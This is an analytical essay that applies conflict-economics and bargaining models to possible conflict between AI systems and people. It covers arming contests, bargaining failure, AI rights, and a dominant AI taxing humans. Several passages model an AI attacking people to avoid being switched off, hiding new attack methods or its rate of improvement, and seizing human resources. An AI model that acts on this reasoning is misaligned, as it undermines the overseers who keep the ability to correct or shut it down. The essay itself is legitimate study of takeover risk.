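When m = 1, the poor side more than doubles its original 10 units, and the ratio of incomes falls from 10 to 2.3. Poorer contenders often improve their position relative to richer ones because they have more reason to fight than to produce. Hirshleifer (1991) named this tendency in *The Paradox of Power* and used it to explain why politics often redistributes income from rich to poor.

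In the strong form of the paradox, the two sides end up with the same income. This happens in the standard model if they are equally productive and the poor side has enough resources to match the rich side's arms. For m = 1, the poor side must have more than a third as many resources as the rich side. With 100 and 40 units, for example, both spend 35 on arms and end up with an income of 35, which leaves the poor side 5 units worse off than it would be in peace.

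The paradox weakens as conflict becomes more decisive. In the table, the poor side ends up with less than its original 10 units once m is above about 2.3. Its relative position still improves slightly at m = 3 and worsens only when m is a little higher. The paradox also depends on the simple way the model adds up output. Skaperdas notes that, under a wide range of conditions, greater resources bring more power if the sides are risk-averse or if their products are more useful in combination.

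Poverty can also limit how much a side gains from fighting. The lecture notes consider a prize that belongs to neither country, with m = 1. If two equally skilled countries can both afford it, each spends a quarter of the prize's value on war and they gain equally, however unequal their wealth. If the prize is worth 100 and the poorer country has only 10, it spends all 10 and gains about 22 after costs, while the richer one gains about 47.

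These results suggest that a new AI would have a stronger incentive to arm than an established one. An AI with 10 units facing people with 100 would be the poorer side and would gain more by arming than by working. If the AI later became much richer than people, the paradox would favour people, as long as conflict was not too decisive. Both conclusions fit a paperclip maximiser imperfectly, because the model assumes that both sides want the same goods. People would not fight over finished paperclips, so an AI that quickly turned its resources into paperclips would have less to defend.

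### Peace without enforcement

Both sides always arm in the standard model because an unarmed side loses everything to a rival with any arms at all. Hirshleifer, in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compares this formula with one in which success depends on the difference between the two sides' arms instead of their ratio. Side 1's share is then

1 / (1 + e^(k(g₂ − g₁)))

where k measures decisiveness. An unarmed side now keeps part of the pool, which might be realistic if its people are hard to find or its goods are hard to move.

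Peace can be an equilibrium under this formula. Suppose that each side has R = 100 units and that k = 0.005. If neither is armed, they split a pool of 200. A first unit of arms would raise one side's share by k/4, a gain of 0.25 units, but it would also shrink the pool by one unit, a loss to that side of 0.5 units. Neither side therefore arms. With equal sides, peace is an equilibrium whenever kR is no greater than 1. When kR equals 1, a side that put everything into arms against an unarmed rival would get 73 per cent of what was left.

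Now suppose that one side, an AI, becomes four times as productive, so the peaceful pool grows to 500. A first unit of arms would now bring people 0.625 units, more than the half unit they would lose, so they arm until they have spent about 47 units. The AI still does not arm, because each unit it spent on arms would remove four units from the pool. People get about 253 units and the AI gets 200.

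Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict And Power In The Absence Of Property Rights*, reached similar conclusions in a more general model. Even a single encounter need not lead to conflict, and agents can cooperate while one dominates the other. Other things being equal, the more an agent's resources are worth in production, the less power it has. In the paper's examples, the two sides cooperate fully only if arms are ineffective and both are similarly productive. If one side is much less productive, it arms and takes the larger share.

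This kind of cooperation can work without trust or goodwill, but only if an unarmed side is hard to rob. It therefore offers less reassurance about an AI that could disable all human defences at once.

### When the winner can use its gains to arm

So far, each side can take only what the other produces, not its original resources. If a side could take land, factories or data centres, it could use them to build more arms for the next fight. Its advantage might then grow with each victory.

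Suppose that each side always spends half of its resources on arms, and that their arms then determine how they divide all the resources for the next round. If one side starts with twice as much as the other, its lead changes as follows:

| Decisiveness (m) | Start | After one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
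| 2 | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 16 to 1 | 256 to 1 |

A lead shrinks when m is below 1 and grows when m is above 1. This simple version leaves out how the sides would change their spending, but it shows why decisiveness matters more when resources themselves are at stake.

In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) defines anarchy as a system in which participants can seize and defend resources without regulation from above. He regards it as a kind of order, which lasts only if extra fighting brings strongly diminishing returns and everyone's income stays above the minimum they need to survive. Otherwise it may give way to disorder or to a more organised system such as a hierarchy.

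In *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, Hausken (2006) writes that the breakdown in Hirshleifer's model occurs when decisiveness (m) is above 1. Hirshleifer treats each side as a single decision-maker. Hausken considers groups whose members each decide how much to contribute, and finds that a mixture of fighting and production can then be stable even when m is well above 1. A likely reason is that a member who fights bears the whole burden but receives only part of the benefit, so each leaves some of the fighting to others.

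That result is not very comforting when one side is an AI. People would have the problem of getting everyone to contribute, but a single AI would not, and copies of it with the same goal might not either. Weak incentives to fight can stabilise a contest between two groups of people, but if only one side has them, the other may win.

### Walls and weapons

In the models discussed so far, the same arms serve for both attack and defence. Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares?*, separate offensive weapons from fortifications and examine when neither side buys offensive weapons and property is completely secure. This would protect people better than an equal balance of arms, because they would lose nothing to theft.

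A simple example, different from Grossman and Kim's model, shows how walls could achieve this. People have goods worth 100 units and spend h units of other resources on walls. An AI sees the walls and then chooses how many units, z, to spend on an attack. People keep a fraction h/(h + θz) of their goods, where θ measures how effective a unit of attack is compared with a unit of defence.

The AI's first unit of attack gains it 100θ/h units, and each further unit gains it less. If h is at least 100θ, even the first unit isn't worth spending, so the AI doesn't attack. When θ = 0.2, people can therefore secure all their goods by spending 20 units on walls. If θ is above 0.5, complete security takes so much spending that people do better with lower walls and some losses.

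| Effectiveness of attack (θ) | Spent on walls | Spent on attack | People's income after costs | AI's gain | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 18.8 | 12.5 | 56.3 | 31.3 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 10.9 | 6.3 | 76.6 | 17.2 |

The total spent on walls and attack first rises and then falls as attack becomes more effective. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, find a related pattern in a model of two states that choose their arms and decide whether to attack. Both states are best off when defence has a large advantage, because attacks are difficult and a few arms are enough to deter them. Their welfare falls as the advantage shifts towards offence, but rises again once offence has a large enough advantage.

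That improvement may not help people facing an AI. In the table, less goes to waste when attack is very effective, but people's own income keeps falling as attack becomes more effective. They spend less on walls only because walls no longer protect them much. A U-shaped total is good for two states that are equally likely to gain from it, but much less so for people who can only defend.

Defence also works only if people know how the AI might attack. Suppose they build 20 units of walls because they think θ is 0.2, but the AI has found a method that raises it to 1. The AI then spends about 25 units on an attack and takes 55 units of goods that people thought were safe. An AI that could discover new methods of attack would have a reason to hide them until people had finished building.

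### How an AI's abilities would affect the outcome

Greater productivity alone tends to make an AI less powerful in these models. It gives up more output for each unit it spends on arms, so it arms less, while people have more to gain by arming. Skaperdas points to the nomads of Central Asia who repeatedly conquered richer and more productive states. He also describes work by Gonzalez in which a country might refuse a better technology, even a free one, because adopting it would put the country at a disadvantage.

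But an AI that was better at production would probably also be better at fighting. The two abilities have opposite effects on the AI's share, so the assumption matters a lot. Suppose that people and an AI each have 100 units and that m = 1. We can make the AI four times as good at production, at turning resources into effective arms, or at both.

| AI is four times better at | AI's spending on arms | People's spending on arms | AI's income | People's income |
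|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Production | 42 | 83 | 83 | 167 |
| Fighting | 33 | 67 | 67 | 33 |
| Both | 31 | 100 | 153 | 124 |

An AI that is better only at production gets a third of the pool. If it is also better at fighting, it gets 55 per cent, although it spends less on arms than before. People still end up with more than the 100 units they could have produced alone, because they take part of the AI's much larger output.

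This last result holds only if conflict is not very decisive. If m were 3 instead of 1, an AI that was four times better at both would get about 193 units and people would get about 52. People would then be better off if the AI had never existed, assuming they had no other rivals.

It is hard to predict whether AI would make conflict more decisive. A method of breaking into one computer may work on millions of identical ones, so a small lead in computer security could bring very large gains. But people and their farms are spread across the world, and an AI would need to control machines in each place to take anything from the people there. Different kinds of conflict could therefore have different values of m, and an AI would gain most by choosing the most decisive kind.

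People also need a minimum income, which the table ignores. In the earlier case with m = 1, a rich AI has 100 units and people have 10. People spend all 10 on arms and live on the 23 units they get from the pool. But if they had to eat 8 of their own units while arming, they could spend only 2 on arms. The AI would then spend about 12 on arms, and people would get about 12 units from the pool.

If people need a minimum income to survive, it also matters whether the formula gives them a share of the pool or a chance of winning all of it. In the original case, people could survive on a guaranteed 30 per cent of the 77 units in the pool. A 30 per cent chance of all 77 is worth the same on average, but leaves them with nothing 70 per cent of the time. An AI might survive such a loss if someone could later restart it from a stored copy, so it could accept risks that people could not.

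## Whether an AI and people would fight or settle

In the models of arming, each side's arms determine its share of what both sides produce, and it makes little difference whether they fight. But because fighting is destructive, two sides that agree on how a fight would probably end could both do better by dividing the resources peacefully. The bargaining theory of war explains why they sometimes fail to.

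The political scientist James Fearon set out a standard version of the theory in 1995. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2024), applies it to AIs with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with people's. He leaves out much weaker AIs, which pose little threat, and much stronger ones, which would have hardly any reason to bargain.

### The bargaining range

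Suppose that an AI and people dispute a stock of resources and that both have already armed. If they fight, the AI wins everything with probability p. Fighting costs the AI c_A and people c_H, measured as fractions of the total. The AI therefore expects p − c_A from a war, and people expect 1 − p − c_H. Both prefer peace if the AI's share is between

p − c_A and p + c_H.

The width of this bargaining range is c_A + c_H, the total cost of fighting, so there is always some settlement that both sides prefer to war.

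For example, suppose the total is 100 units, p is 0.4, and a war would cost the AI 5 units and people 10. The AI expects 35 units from fighting and people expect 50, so both do better with a peaceful split that gives the AI between 35 and 50. An AI that owned nothing would fight unless people gave it at least 35 units. But if its chance of winning were only 4 per cent, it would expect to lose 1 unit by fighting, so it would not fight even if people gave it nothing.

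People who might not survive a defeat would accept even less than 50 units to avoid the gamble, which widens the range.

### When one side knows more about its strength

The two sides may disagree about the AI's chance of winning. If the AI puts it at p_A and people put it at p_H, the AI demands at least p_A − c_A and people offer at most p_H + c_H. They cannot agree if p_A − p_H is greater than c_A + c_H. Suppose the AI has found a flaw in people's defences that raises its chance to 60 per cent, while people believe it is 40 per cent. They fight because the AI demands at least 55 units and people offer at most 50.

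The AI could tell people about its advantage, but an AI without one would gain by making the same claim. It could prove the claim by demonstrating the attack, but people would then repair the flaw.

People may also risk a war without misjudging anything. Suppose they know that the AI's chance of winning is either 20 or 60 per cent, but not which, and can make only one offer. A weak AI would accept 15 units and a strong one would insist on 55. If people offer 55, they keep 45 for certain. If they offer 15, they keep 85 when the AI is weak and expect 30 from a war when it is strong. The low offer is better on average unless they think the AI is more than 73 per cent likely to be strong. If they think it is 30 per cent likely to be strong, they would make the low offer and accept a 30 per cent chance of war.

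Goldstein argues that information would be unusually poor in a conflict with an AI. Nobody knows how to turn an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of victory. There have been no earlier wars between AIs and people to learn from, and researchers have little insight into how an AI will pursue its goals. He acknowledges that this uncertainty might affect both sides equally, in which case they could still agree on the odds, so he adds reasons to expect disagreement. AIs and people may analyse evidence differently, and people who think of AIs as docile tools may not consider that they could lose.

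He proposes better tests of what AIs can do, research into how they work internally, and building AIs that reason more like people. These should help when the two sides disagree about how strong each is now. But better tests could also show people that an AI will soon be much stronger, and that prospect alone can cause a war.

### When a promise cannot bind

Suppose there are now two periods, with 100 units to divide in each, and both sides know the AI is growing stronger. Its chance of winning a war is p in the first period and p′ in the second. A war in the first period decides who gets the resources in both periods, and each side bears its war costs in both. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the second period's payoff relative to the first's.

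If people fight at once, they expect 1 − p − c_H in each period. If they wait, they can at best keep everything in the first period. In the second, the AI will demand at least p′ − c_A, which it could get by fighting, so people keep at most 1 − p′ + c_A. They do better by striking first if

(1 + δ)(1 − p − c_H) > 1 + δ(1 − p′ + c_A),

which simplifies to

δ(p′ − p) > p + c_H + δ(c_H + c_A).

The left side is the discounted rise in the AI's chance of winning. On the right, p + c_H is what people lose in the first period by fighting instead of keeping everything. The rest of the right side is the cost of fighting that a settlement would avoid in the second period.

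If δ = 1, p = 0.1 and both costs are 0.05, the right side is 0.25, so people strike first if they expect p′ to be above 0.35. If they expect it to be 0.5, a war now gives them 85 units in each period, or 170 in all. Waiting gives them at most 100 in the first period and 55 in the second, or 155 in all.

The AI would like to avoid this war, from which it expects only 10 units over the two periods. If it could promise to take no more than 25 units in the second period, people would get 175 by waiting, and both sides would be better off. But nobody could hold it to that promise, and in the second period it could get 45 units by threatening to fight. People foresee this, so they strike instead of waiting.

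They would also strike if the AI might not grow at all. If its chance were equally likely to stay at 0.1 or rise to 0.7, the average would be 0.4, which is above the threshold. The next table shows how the threshold changes with the other numbers.

| AI's chance of winning now | Cost of war to each side | Discount factor | People strike if they expect the AI's later chance to be above |
|---|---|---|---|
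| 2% | 5 | 1 | 19% |
| 10% | 5 | 1 | 35% |
| 10% | 5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 10% | 20 | 1 | 80% |
| 30% | 5 | 1 | 75% |
| 45% | 5 | 1 | No rise is large enough |

People have the most reason to attack while the AI is still weak, and less reason if they would lose a lot in a war. Those losses include whatever the AI would have produced for them, so they are less likely to attack a useful AI. An AI that expects to grow stronger has a reason to hide how fast it is improving.

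Goldstein expects large and sudden shifts in power. AIs improve as developers use more computing power and data, some abilities appear abruptly, and AIs may increasingly improve other AIs. He cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as a case where a state acted before its rival could grow stronger.

Some settlements would shift power. If an AI accepted an off-switch in return for resources, people could switch it off and take the resources back. If people let it improve itself in return for good behaviour, it might soon be strong enough to ignore the agreement. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right to it would allow some shift in power.

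He also considers how far a war would escalate. Human enemies often observe limits that both sides recognise, such as a coastline or the difference between soldiers and civilians. The economist Thomas Schelling called these limits focal points. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side shows restraint, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side should therefore show restraint only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

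An AI may have no cities or civilians that people could spare in return for the AI sparing theirs, and its data centres may stand inside human cities. Goldstein suggests giving AIs a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, so that both sides have a border to respect. This might help limit a war, but a territory with its own power stations and factories would also improve the AI's chance of winning one.

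### An AI that expects people to switch it off

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, examines the decision to attack from the AI's side. The AI earns a reward r in every period it runs, and γ is its discount factor. People switch it off for good with probability h in each period. The AI can instead take over, which costs it C and that period's reward but always succeeds. Nobody can switch it off afterwards. Its confrontation incentive, Δ, is the value of taking over at once minus the value of never doing so:

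Δ = [γr/(1 − γ) − C] − r/(1 − γ(1 − h)).

With r = 1, γ = 0.99 and a 1 per cent chance of shutdown, taking over is worth 99 − C and cooperating is worth about 50. The AI therefore attacks if C, the cost of a takeover, is less than about 49 periods of reward. With γ = 0.9 and a 10 per cent chance of shutdown, it attacks only if C is below about 3.7. More patient AIs accept larger costs because they care more about the future periods they would lose to shutdown.

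People in this model can either trust the AI or try to shut it down first. Saklakov concludes that there is no stable peace when Δ is zero or more, because people who know the AI's incentives will not wait for it to attack. When Δ is negative, peace can be an equilibrium. The result for Δ = 0 requires assuming that people expect an indifferent AI to attack. Without that assumption, trust and cooperation still satisfy the usual definition of equilibrium, because the AI gains nothing by attacking.

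Taking over brings this AI no new resources, so its only motive is to avoid being shut down. If the chance of shutdown, h, were zero, Δ would be −r − C. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the takeover cost C is 20. The AI then cooperates if the chance of shutdown is below about 0.27 per cent per period, and attacks if it is 1 per cent. People could avoid a fight by promising to use the switch less often, but they might later break this promise too. If they become more afraid of the AI and more likely to switch it off, it has more reason to attack.

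The model probably exaggerates the danger from an AI of moderate power, since it assumes takeovers never fail. If a failed attempt left the AI with nothing, an AI facing a 1 per cent shutdown risk and a takeover cost of 1 would attack only if its chance of success were above about 52 per cent. The model also does not let people offer the AI a larger reward for cooperating. Even if certain of success, the same AI would cooperate if people nearly doubled its reward for as long as it worked for them. Saklakov's result therefore applies when the two sides cannot bargain, and does not rule out a deal that both would prefer to conflict.

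### Property and contract rights for AIs

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose a way to make peace worth more to both sides. They start from current law, under which an AI is its owner's property. A company has a reason to delete or retrain an AI that works towards goals the company doesn't share, and the AI has a reason to prevent this. Each side can attack the other or ignore it, with these illustrative payoffs:

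| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI ignores people** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each instead of the 3,000 each would get from peace. The advantage of striking first is so large that there is no bargaining range. Peace produces 6,000 in total, but each side could get 5,000 by a surprise attack, and no division of 6,000 gives both sides that much.

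A law that only forbade people to delete or retrain AIs might not be enough. Salib and Goldstein suppose that people would still make the AI work for them, with a payoff of 1,500 for the AI and 3,500 for people. The AI would obey, since rebelling would bring it only 1,000. But if a surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, this arrangement would leave only 3,999 to share. The AI would need more than 1,000 to obey, and people would need more than 3,000 to prefer the arrangement to leaving the AI alone, so no division would satisfy both. People would also be tempted to withdraw the protection later, because every gain for the AI is a loss for them.

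Salib and Goldstein therefore propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as corporations can. An AI could, for example, invent a vaccine in exchange for computing power to use as it liked. A contract not to fight would be worthless, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts, and each one leaves both sides better off.

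In their example, each trade gives both sides 3 units. After 1,667 trades each has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could get from a surprise attack, so both sides prefer peace.

This calculation gives future trades the same weight as present ones. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would generally just mean more trades are needed, but heavy discounting can mean that no number is enough. If each trade is worth 0.999 times the one before, an endless series is worth only 3,000. For the series to be worth more than 5,000, each trade must be worth more than 0.9994 times the one before. This means valuing a trade a year from now at more than about 80 per cent of one today if the two sides trade daily, or more than about 97 per cent if they trade weekly.

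The rights also leave the bad equilibrium in place, because a side that expects the other to attack still does better by attacking. The game has become a stag hunt, like the one among AIs that could build successors. If future trade is worth 5,001 to each side, a side should hold back only if it is at least 99.9 per cent sure that the other will too. If trade is worth 10,000, it needs to be only 17 per cent sure. Rights would therefore help most if the gains from trade were much larger than the minimum in the example.

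### Who would enforce the rights

A court can make a company pay an AI because the state is stronger than the company. But no court could stop people as a whole from repealing the AI's rights and seizing its property. Salib and Goldstein answer that people would keep the rights because they would lose valuable trade by abolishing them.

This answer treats people as a single decision-maker. Salib and Goldstein point out that a company that deletes a troublesome AI gets most of the benefit, while everyone bears the risk that the AI retaliates. Their article also describes a historical example of the problem, in which the Portuguese Inquisition seized the assets of wealthy merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. This damaged Portugal's trade, but the Inquisition kept the money. An AI could similarly lose its property to a company or government that gained from the seizure, even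 if people as a whole lost by it.

The rights could still change how an AI behaves before any such seizure. An AI that expects people to delete it anyway has nothing to lose from punishment. Salib and Goldstein argue that people could use fines to deter an AI that owns property, as they do with corporations.

If the AI became stronger than the state, people could no longer rely on the state to protect their property and would need the AI to respect it. A group of AIs might support property law because it protected each of them from theft by the others, and people might benefit because they own property too. But the AIs could agree to protect only one another's property. Whether they included people would depend on what people could still offer or threaten.

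### Whether the gains from trade would last

Salib and Goldstein think people might have something to sell for a long time, even to AIs that were better at everything. They rely on comparative advantage, the idea that each side gains by doing the work for which it gives up the least. Suppose that in an hour an AI can do 100 units of research or 50 repairs, while a person can do 1 unit of research or 5 repairs. For each repair, the AI gives up 2 units of research, while the person gives up only 0.2. If the AI gives the person 1 unit of research for each repair, both gain.

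The AI gains more by trading with people than by ignoring them, but it could gain still more by replacing them. In the example, the AI gains 5 units of research an hour from the person's repairs. If the land and energy that support the person could run a machine worth 20 units an hour, the AI would do better by taking them, unless it would lose more than the difference in doing so. Comparative advantage therefore protects people only while their resources are hard to take or their work is worth more to the AI than what else it could do with those resources.

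Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails if human labour loses its value to AIs. The AI could still trade for people's other resources, but only until it had bought the ones it wanted. They also note that cooperation requires both sides to be unsure when trade will end. If both sides knew which trade would be the last, each would have a reason to attack just before it, then to attack before the other did, and so on back to the first trade. Uncertainty would still not be enough if the end were too likely. With 3 units per trade and no other discounting, future trade is worth less than an attack if each trade has more than a 0.06 per cent chance of being the last.

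They cite evidence that trade can make people more peaceful. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But these findings come from groups with similar abilities, so they provide little evidence about trade with an AI that could soon do people's work itself.

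### Whether gradual growth favours compromise

Goldstein cites Fearon's argument that rational sides may still be able to avoid war when power shifts continuously instead of in jumps. He suggests limiting how fast AIs improve, partly by restricting their ability to improve other AIs.

An example with a longer future shows how this could work. Suppose there are 100 units to divide every year, both sides value a unit next year at 0.9 of a unit this year, and a war would cost each side 5 units a year from then on. The AI's chance of winning will rise from 10 to 50 per cent. If people fight now, they can expect 85 units a year.

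If the AI's rise takes one year, people can keep everything for that year but at most 55 units a year afterwards. Waiting is then worth the same to them as a steady income of about 60 units a year, so they strike. If the rise takes 20 years in equal steps, the AI would accept a share of zero for the first seven years because it expects more later. Waiting is then worth about 91 units a year to people on the best terms the AI would accept, so they can settle.

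Slow growth in the AI's chance of winning helps prevent a fight only if the growth is also steady. If that chance stayed at 10 per cent for 19 years and then jumped to 50 per cent, people who foresaw the jump would keep the peace until the last year before it, then attack. Patience also makes compromise harder. If people and the AI valued each year at 0.99 times the year before, people would attack at the start even with 20 years of steady growth, because their eventual losses would matter to them almost as much as immediate ones.

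A peaceful settlement also leaves people with less as the AI becomes more powerful. If the AI had a 95 per cent chance of winning all 100 units and would lose 2 units by fighting, it would demand at least 93, leaving people with at most 7. If it were certain to win without losing anything, people could not protect any share by threatening war, and would keep only what the AI benefited from letting them have.

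## Why a dominant AI might tax people instead of taking everything

An AI that was certain to win a war without losing anything would not need to bargain with people, but it might still want what they produce. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) asks how such an AI would treat people. His AI wants to make paperclips, gives no weight to human welfare, and needs zinc, which people own. Unlike Gans, he assumes that the AI can control any other AIs it employs.

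Thompson first circulated the paper in November 2025 and revised it in June 2026. It goes through four cases, and people's position gets worse in each.

### When people can punish theft

In the mildest case, a government is strong enough to punish the AI. The AI can buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals the zinc, people can accept the loss or spend resources to recover it and punish the AI, for example with a fine or a cap on its electricity.

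Suppose the AI gains 6 by buying the zinc. If it steals the zinc, it gains 10 if people do nothing and loses 5 if they punish it. After a theft, people lose 10 if they do nothing and 4 if they punish the AI, so they would punish it. The AI expects this and buys the zinc. If people instead lost 12 by punishing the AI, they would do nothing and it would steal.

Thompson points out that an AI can obey the law in this case without sharing anybody's values, because it only has to look for the cheapest way to get zinc. He adds that people might sensibly tolerate some thefts by AIs, as they do some ordinary crime, because punishing everything would take too many resources. But an AI could exploit this by stealing a little at a time. If people lose 4 whenever they punish a theft, they do better to ignore a theft of 3, and the AI could repeat that theft indefinitely. People could stop it only by punishing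 small thefts at a loss to deter later ones, which Thompson's game doesn't model because it ends after one round.

### When people can move to a rival AI

If no government can punish the AI, but other AIs are equally strong and each controls its own area, people can move some of their zinc production to a rival's area. Thompson compares this to governments competing for residents, an idea he traces to a 1956 article by Charles Tiebout on local public spending.

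The AI gets the most in a single period by taking all the zinc, but people then leave for good, and its income is lower from then on. It may do better by "skimming", which means taking little enough that people stay.

People gain by leaving for a rival AI only if it takes less from them. Thompson suggests that a rival might have less use for zinc or be more benevolent. A patient rival might take only a little so that the newcomers stay. But the AIs could agree not to compete for people, and an AI strong enough to ignore every government could probably stop people from leaving. Thompson therefore turns to an AI with no rivals.

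### When one AI rules and nobody can leave

This case draws on Mancur Olson's work on predatory government. A ruler who can tax everybody has an encompassing interest in their output, because the ruler's income falls if they produce less. In Thompson's model, an AI with this interest may tax people moderately so that they keep producing zinc.

Let S be what the AI gets by seizing everything now, and s what it gets in each later period, when people have little reason to produce. If it taxes them instead, it gets T in every period, starting now. As before, δ is its discount factor. Taxing people forever is worth T + δT + δ²T and so on, which adds up to T/(1 − δ). The AI therefore taxes people if

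T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

The numerator is the AI's immediate gain from seizing everything instead of taxing, and the denominator is the fall in its income afterward. The same condition applies to skimming when there are rival AIs, but s is then low because people have moved away.

With S = 100, T = 30 and s = 5, the AI taxes people if δ is at least 0.74. At δ = 0.8, taxing is worth 150 units and seizure 120. At δ = 0.7, taxing is worth 100 and seizure about 112, so the AI takes everything. In the next table, T stays at 30 and the other numbers change.

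| AI's income per period after seizure (s) | Discount factor needed if S = 100 | Discount factor needed if S = 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| 15 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 25 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 30 or more | None is high enough | None is high enough |

The AI has to be more patient to prefer taxation if people have more for it to seize (S), or if it would still get a good income each period afterwards (s). Once s reaches the tax it could collect each period (T), even the most patient AI takes everything, because doing so no longer reduces its later income. A less patient AI would take everything at a lower s. With δ = 0.9, S = 100 and T = 30, it would do so once s reached about 22.

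Thompson takes the tax revenue, T, as given, but it has an upper limit if people work less when the AI takes more. Suppose people would produce 120 units without a tax, and each percentage point of tax reduces this by 1.2 units. The AI's best rate is then 50 per cent, at which people produce 60 units and it takes 30. A rate of 75 per cent would bring in only 22.5. This response to taxation protects people only to the extent that they are able to work less. If they had to work to avoid starving, the AI's best rate could be much higher.

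### How patient the AI would be

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because most of its existence would lie in the future. People can back up a digital AI, so it has no natural lifespan.

But an AI that expected to live forever might prefer resources now if it could invest them. If it could turn 100 units into 150 by the next period, a unit next period would be worth only 0.67 units today, which is below the threshold of 0.74, so the AI would take everything even with s = 5. An AI that was growing fast would therefore be more likely to seize people's resources than one that had run out of good investments. An AI that thought it might lose control of people to a rival would also give less weight to future taxes.

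Some AI safety researchers have suggested building AIs that care only about the near future, because such AIs would have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that this could backfire, since a short-sighted AI would take everything instead of taxing people. He is right about an AI that is already dominant, but an AI usually has to invest to become dominant, and a short-sighted one is less likely to. His warning would matter most if a short-sighted AI could gain power quickly, or if somebody gave it power.

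He also thinks the AI might limit its own power, as some human rulers have. If it promised a fixed tax or a maximum share, people might produce more, and the AI could collect more revenue. But nobody could enforce this promise, so people could rely on it only while the AI expected to gain more from future taxes than from breaking its word.

Thompson treats enslavement as a version of the same case, because a slave-owner can claim what people produce without paying them a market price for it. Such an AI would leave people enough to stay productive, and would have a reason not to torture them if torture reduced their output. This seems to follow from the model, but it offers people little protection. Human slave-owners often used violence because it made people work harder. Under the model, the AI would also have no reason to support people who cannot work, such as the very old, unless others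 would produce less without them.

### When the AI has only one chance to take

In the last case, the AI has no long-term interest in what people produce, perhaps because there are many powerful AIs and none can count on taking from the same people again. Thompson adapts Peter Leeson's 2007 model of banditry in late precolonial west central Africa, in which people who could not defend themselves traded with bandits on credit.

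People move first. If they produce a lot of zinc for sale, the AI steals it, so they produce only what they need themselves. The AI could steal this small amount, but Thompson assumes that it would do better to ignore people and spend its time on something else, which is worth I. Its remaining option is to pay people now for zinc that they will deliver later. The trade is worth E to the AI on delivery and βE today, where β is its discount factor for that delay. It pays in advance if

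β ≥ I/E.

If E is 50 and I is 20, for example, β must be at least 0.4. If the AI has a better alternative worth 45, β must be at least 0.9. A less patient AI ignores people, who then live on what they produce for themselves.

This result depends on people keeping their side of the bargain, which they do in the model because the AI would otherwise take what little they have. But in Thompson's model, people get the same benefit from the advance whether or not they do the work. Suppose producing the zinc takes effort worth 20 to them, and the AI could take only 5 if they broke their promise. They would then do better to keep the advance and produce nothing, so an AI that foresaw this would not pay the advance.

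The AI could solve this problem by threatening people with something worse than losing 5 units. But a threat that could make them repay a debt could also make them work without pay, so being able to withhold work gives people bargaining power only if the AI can't force them to work.

*The benevolence of the butcher*, an earlier essay about people who own AIs, raises a different problem with withholding work. If 10,000 people owned all the AIs and robots, they could trade with one another and leave everybody else to manage alone. Strikes would be useless because nobody would want the strikers' labour. The essay and Thompson's paper both quote Adam Smith's remark that we get our dinner from the butcher's self-interest and not from his benevolence. They draw opposite conclusions because the owners in the essay, unlike Smith's butcher, don't need customers.

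In Thompson's terms, E would then be lower than I, so no β below 1 could satisfy the condition. Under his model, the AI would ignore people. Being ignored might be tolerable for people if they kept their farms and mines, but the model leaves these out. An AI could steal the land and machines people would use for future production, even if, as Thompson argues, it cannot steal what they have not yet produced.

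### The conditions for the worst outcome

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is short-sighted. He therefore thinks catastrophe is less likely than the usual argument about powerful AIs with bad goals suggests.

These safeguards depend on one another more than his summary implies. When people can move to a rival, an AI too impatient to care enough about losing them will still rob them before they go. Leaving then reduces only their later losses, and they can leave only if the AI hasn't killed them.

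His formula also allows a patient AI to take everything from people who cannot punish it or leave, as long as s is at least as large as T. The optimistic conclusion therefore also requires that the AI get more by taxing people than it could get from their land, energy and materials without them.

### Whether people would be worth taxing

In a footnote, Thompson bases the case for taxation on comparative advantage, which Salib and Goldstein also use in their argument for AI rights. An AI might be better than people at producing zinc, but its computing power could be worth more when used to engineer interstellar travel or design nanomachines. It would then leave the mining to people and tax what they produced.

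The economist Tyler Cowen welcomed Thompson's paper in *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution. He had been asking for formal models of disaster from AI and counted the paper as a contribution. He did not assess its argument. Others had already objected to using comparative advantage in this way.

An example from *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* shows both the argument and its weakness. A person uses 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI uses 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and trades it for two hamburgers, she gets them for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000. The AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20, so both gain.

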